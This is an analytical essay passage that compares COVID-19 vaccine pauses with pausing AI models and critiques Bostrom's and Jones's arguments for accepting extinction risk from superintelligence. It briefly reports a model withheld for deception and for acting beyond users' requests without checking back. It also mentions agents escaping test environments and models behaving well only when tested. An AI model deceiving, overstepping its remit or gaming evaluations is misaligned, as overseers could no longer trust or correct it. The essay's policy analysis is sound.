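The vaccinations that the American pause delayed would have caused very few clots. The CDC's projections imply that Americans had been getting about 1.1 million Johnson & Johnson doses every ten days, the length of the pause. At the later rate of 3.2 clotting cases per million doses, that many doses would have caused three or four cases and perhaps one death.

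The delay could have done more harm than that. If all 1.1 million people had waited ten days, about 60 of them might have died of COVID-19 as a result, based on the CDC's monthly figures and its projection that a little over a third of recipients would be 50 or older. The real number was probably much lower, because pharmacies had plenty of Pfizer's and Moderna's vaccines.

The better argument for pausing is that it got doctors' attention. On the first day, the CDC warned them not to treat these clots with heparin. Because heparin is the usual treatment, a doctor who missed the warning might have given it to a young woman with a severe headache and a clot in her brain. The pause also gave investigators time to find nine more cases and establish who was most at risk.

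Britain's experience weakens this argument. Its regulator warned doctors and collected reports while vaccination continued, and the share of British patients with the syndrome who died still fell from about 24% among the first cases to about 18% overall. Better treatment probably explains part of the decline, though doctors may also have begun to report milder cases. A pause may spread a warning faster than a letter does, but nobody has measured how many lives the extra speed saved.

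Supporters also argued that people trust a vaccine more when they see officials act on bad news, while critics expected this to reduce trust. A writer in UnHerd (2021) called the European suspensions "stupid and harmful" and was sure they had caused more deaths than they prevented, though he accepted that the balance was close for people under 30.

### Did the pauses put people off?

The pauses clearly damaged the reputation of the paused vaccines. MacNeil and colleagues cite polls in which the share of Americans willing to take Johnson & Johnson's vaccine fell from 49% to 19%. The loss mattered little if those people took a different vaccine. The dispute is over whether they and others avoided vaccination altogether.

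Jain and Lorgelly (2022), in *The impact of pausing the Oxford-AstraZeneca COVID-19 vaccine on uptake in Europe*, compared the growth in vaccination before and after the pause in 19 European countries that paused and 9 that did not, adjusting for vaccine supply. By early May the share of adults with a first dose of any vaccine was 0.5 percentage points lower in the countries that paused, a difference that chance could easily explain. But the study included too few countries to detect a moderate effect. Its published significance level implies that the true effect could have been anything from a loss of about 6 points to a gain of about 5.

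*Trust and COVID-19 vaccine hesitancy* (Carrieri, Guthmuller and Wübker, 2023) used weekly surveys of more than 35,000 people in the EU. The share who said they were unlikely to get vaccinated rose by 4 percentage points in the week after the suspensions, then mostly fell back. The rise was over 8 percentage points larger among people with low trust in science than among those with high trust, whose answers hardly changed.

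These two results are compatible. Jain and Lorgelly had figures only every three weeks, so they could have missed a scare that lasted one week. The suspensions may also have affected countries that kept using the vaccine. Carrieri and colleagues describe a study of eight Western countries which found that people became more hesitant partly because other countries had suspended the vaccine. If so, comparing countries that suspended it with those that didn't would understate the harm from suspension.

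The American evidence is more sharply divided. Daily vaccinations fell by about 13% in the week before 26 April, from 3.38 million to 2.95 million, according to Advisory Board (2021). *Modeling Vaccination as a Diffusion Process* (Kohler, 2022), a Stanford undergraduate thesis, treated vaccination like the spread of a new technology and estimated how it would have continued without the pause. It estimated that the pause led to 1.2 million fewer first doses a week, or 11 million fewer by mid-June, and as many as 500 extra deaths from COVID-19. That many deaths would far exceed any clot deaths the pause prevented.

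His estimate has the same weakness as Peltzman's count of lost drugs, because it blames one event for the gap between a model's forecast and what happened. More than half of American adults had already had a dose, and the most eager people had gone first, so vaccination would probably have slowed that spring anyway. The economics blog Marginal Revolution's *The Disastrous J&J Pause* (2021) replies that younger people had only recently begun to get vaccinated in large numbers, yet their rate dropped at the same time as everyone else's. This objection is fair, but it rests only on the timing.

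Surveys mostly found less damage. *Impact of vaccine pause due to Thrombosis with thrombocytopenia syndrome* (Salmon, Schuh and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 56,193 unvaccinated Americans. The share who were hesitant rose by 0.7 percentage points a day before the pause and 0.4 points a day during it, then levelled off. The paper interprets this as a sign that public confidence was resilient, but the trend is hard to interpret. Willing people leave the unvaccinated group when they get vaccinated, so the hesitant share of that group can rise even if nobody changes their mind. The levelling off could mean that willing people had stopped getting vaccinated.

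Interviewing the same people twice avoids this problem. Researchers re-interviewed 1,143 unvaccinated people during the pause and found that their intentions to get vaccinated had stayed broadly stable (Northwestern University, 2021). That makes a loss of 11 million vaccinations hard to believe, though people who say they still intend to get vaccinated may keep putting it off.

On this evidence, the pauses probably caused a brief scare and little lasting harm where other vaccines were available. But the pauses prevented so few clots that even a small lasting effect would have cancelled the benefit. Britain's policy looks better than either a long suspension or carrying on unchanged. Britain kept giving the vaccine to the people who gained most from it and offered younger adults a different one.

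### What made a pause workable

Officials could pause a vaccine after six cases because doctors and patients in the United States can report any illness after vaccination to a national system, and the CDC and FDA could check the medical records within days. The harm was also easy to recognise because each patient had a rare combination of clots and low platelets, and symptoms began 6 to 15 days after vaccination. The heart attacks caused by Vioxx were harder to recognise.

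The delay was tolerable where another vaccine was available. South Africa had no alternative when it paused Johnson & Johnson's vaccine in April 2021, and its vaccination of health workers stopped for two weeks as a new wave of infections was beginning. Absolutely Maybe's *So What Was the Impact of Those Covid Vax Safety Pauses?*, a review of 12 studies, suggests the pause had its worst effects there.

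Finally, someone has to be able to lift the pause. The American advisers met in public twice in ten days and reviewed the case counts and the vaccine's estimated benefits.

### When AI companies stop

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" because it showed high levels of deception and went beyond what users had asked without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) called the decision a delay, while *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that the company had cancelled the launch. A week before the announcement, OpenAI had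 also paused training of its most advanced models.

This was more like a drug company abandoning a pill after a bad trial than like a vaccine pause, because the public had never used the model. Anthropic's suspension of live internet access in its own tests was also internal. The closest match to the April 2021 vaccine pause is Anthropic's suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for about three weeks from mid-June 2026. It showed that a developer can stop and restart a hosted model.

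When a company withholds an AI model, users usually have a substitute. When OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, its customers still had GPT-6 Astra, launched that same month. But a substitute is less reassuring when the danger is to other people. Americans who took Pfizer's vaccine instead of Johnson & Johnson's avoided the clots, but if one company stops offering a model that can attack computer networks, an attacker may find a rival's model just as useful. A pause would therefore have to cover every model with the same dangerous ability.

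AI models are monitored less well than the vaccines were. Doctors with no ties to AstraZeneca identified the clotting syndrome, whereas most of the evidence about an AI model's behaviour is in transcripts held by its developer. The developer also decides privately when to restart. OpenAI said it would resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", which leaves the company to decide what counts as a safeguard and when it is confident. It could have followed the example of the CDC's advisers by publishing how often the model misbehaved, how that compared with the previous model, and what result would justify a release.

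Some AI harms appear early and can be recognized from a single case. If an agent breaks into a website, one transcript can be enough to prove it, and the company can stop the model that day. A gradual loss of trust in the news would not show up this way. The vaccine precedent applies least well to catastrophic risk. Officials could wait for six clotting cases before pausing a vaccine, but waiting for even one catastrophe might be waiting too long. A pause would have to follow a near miss, such as an agent that escapes its test environment and does no damage. Developers and regulators would need to agree before release which near misses would stop a model, since a company with a popular product will be tempted to call the first one harmless.

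## Can very large promised benefits justify a chance of catastrophe?

Officials who paused COVID-19 vaccines had to weigh the people the vaccines might injure against those who might die waiting. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) applies similar reasoning to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly every intellectual task. He argues that even a high chance of killing everyone could be worth accepting, because people are already dying of diseases that such AI might cure. Bostrom, a philosopher, takes the danger seriously, and his earlier work helped persuade many people that AI could cause human extinction.

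### Surgery for a fatal condition

Bostrom compares building superintelligence to heart surgery, rather than to Russian roulette as some opponents do. A patient with severe heart disease will probably die within months without an operation. The operation might kill him today, but if it succeeds he gains many years. In Bostrom's analogy, everyone alive is that patient. Disease, ageing and accidents kill about 170,000 people a day, and superintelligence might prevent most of those deaths.

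Bostrom's simplest calculation compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. He supposes that success would give everyone the death rate of a healthy person in their early twenties, about 0.07% a year. At that constant rate, people would live another 1/0.0007 years on average, or roughly 1,400. If the launch kills everyone with probability x, the average person can expect (1 − x) × 1,400 more years, which is more than 40 whenever x is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

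A smaller benefit justifies much less risk. If success raised the average from 40 years to only 60, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or about 33%. If life also became twice as good, each later year would count double and the limit would rise to 1 − 40/120, or 67%.

The 97% figure also depends on people valuing a year of life in the distant future as much as next year. If they instead value each year 3% less than the one before, the formulas in Bostrom's appendix give the 40 years a value of about 18 full-value years and the 1,400 years a value of about 33, so the limit falls to 44%. Bostrom acknowledges that few people would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining life or killed them at once.

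### Waiting for a safer operation

A heart patient can also postpone surgery until a safer method is available. Bostrom's next model assumes that safety research reduces the risk of catastrophe by a fixed percentage each year, while 2.5% of people die of other causes each year.

Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 50% and research cuts it by a tenth each year. Waiting a year lowers the risk by about 5 percentage points. But each person has a 2.5% chance of dying during that year and missing a launch that had a 50% chance of success, which reduces their chance of benefiting by about 1.25 points, so waiting is clearly better. Once the risk is down to 10%, another year lowers it by only 1 point, while the reduction from deaths is about 2.25 points, so launching is better. The two effects balance at a risk of about 19%.

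In general, the best time to launch in the model is when the risk has fallen to (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r). Here m₀ is the present death rate of 0.025, m₁ is the later rate of 1/1,400, and r is −ln(1 − g), where g is the fraction by which research cuts the risk each year. The table applies this formula.

| Yearly cut in risk | Launch when risk is no higher than | Wait if risk starts at 10% | Wait if it starts at 25% | Wait if it starts at 50% | Wait if it starts at 95% |
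|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None | None | 31 years |
| 5% | 32% | None | None | 9 years | 21 years |
| 10% | 19% | None | 3 years | 9 years | 15 years |
| 20% | 10% | 1 month | 4 years | 7 years | 10 years |
| 50% | 3% | 1.6 years | 2.9 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |

In the model, slow safety research strengthens the case for launching a dangerous system, because waiting does little to reduce the risk. That reasoning may suit a patient whose surgeons know of no way to make an operation safer, but it is a perverse rule for an industry, since companies that neglected safety research could cite their own slow progress as a reason to launch.

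Bostrom expects the fastest progress to come just after developers have built a system capable enough to be superintelligent, because researchers could then study that system directly. In his more detailed models, the best strategy is therefore often what he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means getting to that point quickly and then pausing for months or a few years before full release.

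In one version with safety tests, a system with an 80% chance of causing catastrophe fails each test 80% of the time, so repeated failures are a reason for developers to wait. The tests can identify a terrible system but can't reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% risk. With about eight billion people alive, that difference amounts to 800 million expected deaths. Real tests could be even less informative if a model behaved well only when it detected a test.

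Pausing has dangers of its own. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) separates the danger of further development from the danger of standing still. During a pause nobody builds a more capable model, but criminals can still steal or misuse existing ones. The paper also notes that a laboratory will have more computing power when it resumes after a pause. Bostrom adds that a pause could push the work into military programmes or less careful countries, or become permanent. These are good reasons to design a pause carefully, but weaker reasons to launch a system that has a one-in-five chance of killing everyone.

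### How much risk is extra wealth worth?

Superintelligence might also make people much richer. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the economist Jones (2023) weighs that gain against the risk of extinction. He begins with AI that makes consumption (what people spend on goods and services) grow by 10% a year, but each year of using it carries a 1% chance that everyone dies. Jones says he made up the risk figure to illustrate the trade-off.

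Americans value a year of life at about $250,000, roughly six times what an average person consumes in a year. A 1% chance of catastrophe from using the AI for one more year is therefore an expected loss of 6% of a year's consumption, for a gain of 10%. But as people get richer, they value staying alive more relative to buying more things. Once a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, the expected loss equals the gain and people should stop using the AI.

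How long people should use the AI depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, they should use it for 40 years, accepting a 33% chance of extinction to become 55 times richer. If each doubling adds only half as much well-being as the one before, they should stop after four and a half years, when they would be 57% richer and the total risk would be 4%. If the yearly risk were 2% instead of 1%, they should not start at all, because the expected loss would be 12% from the beginning.

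Jones's second model has a single gamble at the start instead of a yearly risk. The table shows the highest chance of extinction that would be worth accepting. The last column assumes that AI also halves the death rate, which raises average life expectancy in the model from 100 to 200 years.

| Well-being from each doubling of consumption | 10% growth | Infinite consumption at once | 10% growth and half the death rate |
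|---|---|---|---|
| Almost as much as from the doubling before | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| Half as much | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| A quarter as much | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

In the lower two rows, spending can add only so much to a person's well-being, so even infinite wealth justifies little risk. Jones finds these rows more plausible, and much of the economic literature makes the same assumption. Longer lives justify far more risk because extra years of life don't lose value the way extra spending does.

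Amodei estimates a 10% to 25% chance that AI will destroy humanity, which is well above the risk that wealth alone could justify in the lower two rows. The case for accepting such a risk therefore depends almost entirely on AI making people live much longer.

Jones notes that delay may be better if it would make AI safer. Houlden's 2024 summary and extension of the model, *The AI Dilemma*, added the option of pausing. After correcting an error in his code in 2025, Houlden found that a pause was the best choice in some cases.

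### Who agreed to the operation?

A heart patient decides whether to risk his own life in surgery. A surgeon who operated on him against his will could not justify it by showing that the operation raised his life expectancy. Adding up expected years of life misses this difference. *Risk Ethics*, an encyclopedia article, explains that a strictly utilitarian calculation draws no moral line between risking one's own life for a benefit and risking someone else's.

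The mathematician Olle Häggström's main complaint in *Full speed ahead!* is that Bostrom "says not a word about consent". Häggström thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds superintelligence, though he does not ask for everyone's agreement, which would amount to a ban. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), tens of thousands of people signed a statement with a similar demand, calling for a prohibition until there was scientific consensus on safety and "strong public buy-in".

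The patients on a ward can't vote to operate on one who refuses, because a majority vote is not consent. But no decision about superintelligence can respect everyone's wishes. Launching it would impose a risk on people who reject it, while banning it would deny a possible cure to dying people who want one. Someone has to decide for all of them, and a public decision is easier to defend than one made by a few companies that stand to profit.

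The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson suggests a test for such decisions. He argues that everyone has a right not to be exposed to risk by others, but that society may override it when the risk is part of a fair system that works to that person's advantage. Steigleder points out in *Risk and Rights* that a right with no exceptions would have absurd results, because people in modern societies constantly expose one another to small risks. Road traffic arguably passes Hansson's test. A pedestrian faces some danger from drivers, but she also eats food that came by lorry, and the law makes drivers carry insurance.

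Superintelligence doesn't yet pass the test. A farmer in Malawi would face the same chance of extinction as a shareholder in California, but nobody has promised her any of the cures. Companies and governments could improve the case by guaranteeing access to the benefits and giving people like her a say.

### What a vaccinator can tell each child

Frick's *Contractualism and social risk* (2015) offers perhaps the best moral defence of vaccination that doesn't simply add up lives. Frick is a contractualist, so he thinks an act is right only if it can be justified to each person it affects.

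*On Ex Ante Contractualism* (Rüger, 2018) considers a virus that will kill a million children unless they are vaccinated. One vaccine saves them all but paralyses one leg of each child. Another gives each child a 99.9% chance of full health and a 0.1% chance of death, so about 1,000 will die. If a healthy life is worth 10 and a life with a paralysed leg is worth 8, the riskier vaccine has an expected value of 9.99 (0.999 × 10) for every child, compared with 8 for the other. Frick would choose the riskier vaccine, because the vaccinator could truthfully tell each child, including those who later died, that it had been in their best interest. He would reject a vaccine that was certain to fail for 1,000 children known by name, because nobody could truthfully say this to them.

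Rüger objects that knowing who the victims are should not matter so much. Suppose doctors know that a vaccine will fail for exactly 1,000 children but have lost the list of their names. Each child now has the same 99.9% chance as before, so Frick must allow the vaccine, even though 1,000 children are as certain to die as they would be if doctors still had the list. Rüger prefers to judge a policy by the worst loss that someone will suffer under it. But in the original example, that would mean accepting a million paralysed legs to prevent 1,000 deaths, which is also hard to accept.

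*Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* raises another problem for views like Frick's. Such views have difficulty explaining why someone who is injured is owed compensation if the risk was in her interest when she faced it. Vaccine funds compensate such people anyway, and an acceptable defence of vaccination should probably include a promise of compensation, which nobody could keep after human extinction.

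Frick's argument works for vaccines because all the children face the same danger and have the same prospects, but people's interests in superintelligence differ. Suppose success would add 20 years to every life. A small child with 75 years ahead of her should accept a risk of at most 1 − 75/95, or 21%. A woman of 80 with nine years left could accept up to 1 − 9/29, or 69%. At a risk of 30%, a launch would be in the older woman's interest but against the child's.

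If success really brought 1,400 years of life, the child would also gain from a launch at any risk below about 95%. But she would usually do better to wait for a safer system, while the woman of 80 might die before it arrived. Bostrom accepts that people who are old, sick or poor have reason to want an earlier launch than those who are young and comfortable. He thinks this favours speed, because many theories of justice give extra weight to the worst off. But it also means that no launch date is best for everyone, so a developer couldn't give each person the justification that Frick's vaccinator can give each child.

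### Is a chance that all die like certain death for most?

Bostrom's simplest calculation gives the same result for two very different cases. In the first, superintelligence has a 97% chance of killing all eight billion people and a 3% chance of giving them 1,400 years of life each. In the second, it is certain to kill 97% of people, chosen at random, and the 240 million survivors get the same long lives. Each person's odds are the same in both cases, and Bostrom notes that the probability in his calculation could stand for the expected share of people who die.

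Almost everyone would call the second plan mass murder. Critics conclude that a calculation that gives the same result for both cases is a poor reason to accept the first. They add that the gamble is worse in one respect, because 240 million survivors could have children and rebuild, while extinction would leave nobody to do so.

Bostrom has replied that the calculation shows only when a launch would raise life expectancy, not when the risk is acceptable, and that his later models include more of what matters. He also thinks that deliberately killing a random share of humanity might be wrong in a way that letting technology advance is not. Many people accept some difference between killing and allowing deaths, but a company that builds and launches a system with a known chance of killing everyone does more than allow something to happen. Bostrom's distinction also depends on moral considerations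 that the calculation leaves out.

Jones's models also treat a 10% chance of extinction as equivalent to the death of 10% of the population. He acknowledges that many people consider the chance of extinction worse, and that their view would justify lower limits than his.

### People who have not been born

Bostrom considers only the interests of people who already exist. If the aim is instead to keep humanity going, delay does much less harm, because humanity survives a 2.5% yearly death rate even though it is a disaster for the people who die. Waiting would threaten humanity only if some other catastrophe, such as a nuclear war, destroyed it in the meantime.

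Suppose the chance of such a catastrophe is 0.1% a year, safety research still cuts the AI risk by a tenth each year, and success ends the danger. Replacing the death rate in the earlier formula with 0.1% gives 0.001/(0.001 + 0.105), so people should wait until the AI risk is below about 1%, instead of 19%.

Bostrom acknowledges that very long delays could be best for humanity as a whole if they made extinction less likely, as his own 2003 paper showed, but he leaves that perspective for later work. Häggström finds this evasive, because Bostrom can disown any reckless conclusion as merely the result of one moral assumption, while politicians may remember only that a famous philosopher favoured speed.

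In discussions of the paper, Bostrom has answered that philosophers often work out one moral view at a time, and that governments in practice come closer to serving living citizens than to serving all possible future generations. Both points are fair, and the second fits how governments spend money, with far more going to today's pensions than to the distant future. But very few voters would be indifferent to the end of humanity, and a government can care most about its living citizens without ignoring everyone who comes later.

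People alive today also care about their descendants. Bostrom finds that concern for relatives roughly cancels out, because grandparents want their grandchildren to be safe while the young want their grandparents to live. But he counts only relatives who already exist, so his calculation leaves out the loss to a couple who hope to have children in ten years.

Jones found a case in which caring more about the future justifies more risk. If AI permanently halved the death rate, every later generation would live longer, and the acceptable risk of catastrophe could exceed 90%. But this result compares using AI now with never using it. If people could get the same long lives 50 years later at much lower risk, future generations would lose almost nothing from the delay.

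### Estimates without a trial

A heart surgeon can tell a patient how many earlier patients died on the operating table, but nobody has such a record for superintelligence. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) reports that median forecasts of human extinction are often around 5%, while 38% to 51% of researchers see at least a 10% chance of a disaster on that scale. The paper uses 15% for a broader category of catastrophe and describes its sources as very uncertain. By the table above, a starting risk of 5% would usually mean launching at once, while 25% could mean waiting four years. Experts are too divided to establish which starting risk is right.

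Hansson's *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* argues that a rational decision-maker should allow for the possibility that the experts are wrong. That possibility is a reason to distrust a plan that would be justified if the risk were 10% but disastrous if it were 40%. It doesn't justify assuming the worst, because the experts could be overestimating the risk as well as underestimating it.

The benefits are just as uncertain, and they affect the answer more. Suppose there is only a 1 in 10 chance that a successful superintelligence would extend lives to 1,400 years, and that otherwise people would live 40 more years. The average after success would be 176 years, and the highest acceptable risk of extinction would still be 1 − 40/176, or 77%. Even a 1 in 100 chance of living that long would justify a 25% risk. In this kind of calculation, a large enough promised benefit can justify almost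 any danger, even if that benefit is unlikely.

A drug company can't justify a chance of catastrophe with promised benefits, because the FDA counts a drug's benefits only once the company has shown that they exist. Hopeful forecasts can be very wrong, as they were for the heart drugs encainide and flecainide.

If applied strictly, this rule would forbid superintelligence forever, since nobody can test its cures before building it. Medicine makes exceptions for dying patients, who can sometimes take experimental drugs before the final trials. But those patients choose for themselves, and their doctors usually have some earlier evidence. A reasonable version of the rule for AI would give little weight to benefits that companies only forecast. It would give them more weight as less powerful systems deliver measurable gains of the same kind.

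A mistake that caused extinction would also be permanent, because nobody would be left to correct it. Regulators misjudged the risks of thalidomide, Vioxx and the 2016 polio vaccine switch, but in each case people were alive to notice the error and limit the damage. A government that delays superintelligence for too long can reverse its decision, though it can't bring back those who died in the meantime.

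### What AI has delivered so far

By late 2026, AI had clearly delivered important results in mathematics. Those results make it more plausible that AI could also make great discoveries in biology. They don't show how quickly those discoveries would save lives, because a computer can check a proof but a new drug has to be tested in people.

The closest thing to a cure is rentosertib, a drug still in trials for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, which scars the lungs and usually kills within a few years. In September 2026 the first patient received it in a Phase 3 trial, the large final test before a company seeks approval. Insilico Medicine, which used AI to find the drug, describes this in *Insilico Medicine Doses First Patient in GENESIS-IPF-3* as the first Phase 3 trial of a drug from generative AI.

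In an earlier trial with 71 patients, the 18 on one dose level could breathe out about 98 millilitres more air after 12 weeks, while those on a placebo could breathe out about 20 less. That is encouraging, but 18 patients is a small group. The lead investigator expects approval to take another three to four years if all goes well. A cleverer AI would shorten that wait only if it also found faster ways to test drugs.

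Driverless cars, which don't require superintelligence, offer more direct evidence that AI can protect lives. According to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026), Waymo compared more than 270 million driverless miles with human driving and found 82% fewer crashes that caused injuries. The company did the analysis itself, but it counted real injuries over a stated distance.

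The economic gains so far are much smaller than Jones assumed. American output per hour, which should rise quickly if AI helps people produce much more, was 2.1% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. AI has not yet delivered the promised growth of 10% a year, cures for most diseases or lives of 1,400 years.

### Could people get the benefits with less risk?

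Vioxx's benefits counted in its favour only if patients couldn't get them more safely from other painkillers. The same applies to superintelligence. If existing AI models can help researchers find drugs, those drugs are not a reason to build something much more dangerous.

Better medicine would also lower the acceptable risk. Suppose ordinary research, helped by existing AI, raised the average remaining life from 40 years to 50, and superintelligence would raise it to 60. The acceptable risk would fall from 33% to 1 − 50/60, or 17%. If superintelligence promised 1,400 years instead, the acceptable risk would fall only from 97% to 96%. Safer substitutes with small benefits will therefore not satisfy people who believe in the very large one.

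The safer alternative to building superintelligence now is building it later. In Bostrom's example, people who become confident that medicine will cut age-related decline by 90% within five years might choose to wait 50 years for a much safer superintelligence. Their risk of dying during that wait would be no higher than the risk they now face in under ten years. Bostrom considers such a breakthrough more likely if superintelligence is still several decades away, but he doesn't estimate how likely it is. That estimate matters a great deal, because money spent on treating ageing directly would reduce deaths during the wait without adding any risk from AI.

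Specialised AI systems could provide some of the benefits promised from superintelligence. A program trained to predict how proteins fold can help a chemist without being able to run a company or attack a computer network. People can still misuse such tools, particularly in biology, and the tools may never match what a superintelligence could do. But regulators can test them for a particular purpose, and researchers can measure their benefits before anyone builds a more general system.

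### Which versions of the argument survive?

Bostrom is right that delay harms people. Anyone who wants a permanent ban should explain why it would be worth losing the lives that safe superintelligence might have saved. His argument also works well for dying patients who want to risk only their own lives, and it supports giving them easier access to experimental treatments.

The claim that a 97% risk is worth taking fails as a guide to public decisions because it depends on a lifespan nobody has shown to be possible and leaves out consent, future generations and the difference between most people dying and everyone dying. The argument that greater wealth justifies the risk fails at the levels of risk Amodei describes, unless people's well-being keeps rising almost as fast however rich they become.

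A more modest version of the argument could succeed. Launching superintelligence would look much more like introducing a vaccine if careful testing put the chance of extinction far below 1%, less powerful systems had already extended lives in proper trials, waiting would bring little extra safety, and people had agreed through their governments. None of these conditions holds in December 2026.

"Slow to berth" is also good advice. "Swift to harbor" is riskier, because a developer that hurries to build a dangerous system has to keep it secure and be able to stop. Bostrom writes that the leading companies are only a few months ahead of their rivals, so none of them could pause alone for much longer than that. But if the risk starts at 25% and research cuts it by a tenth to a half each year, his formula gives a wait of three to four years. A pause that long would need an agreement among the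 leading developers and their governments. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* argues that countries could accept such an agreement out of self-interest if they judged the danger high enough, since a government gains nothing from winning the race if the winning system kills its own citizens.
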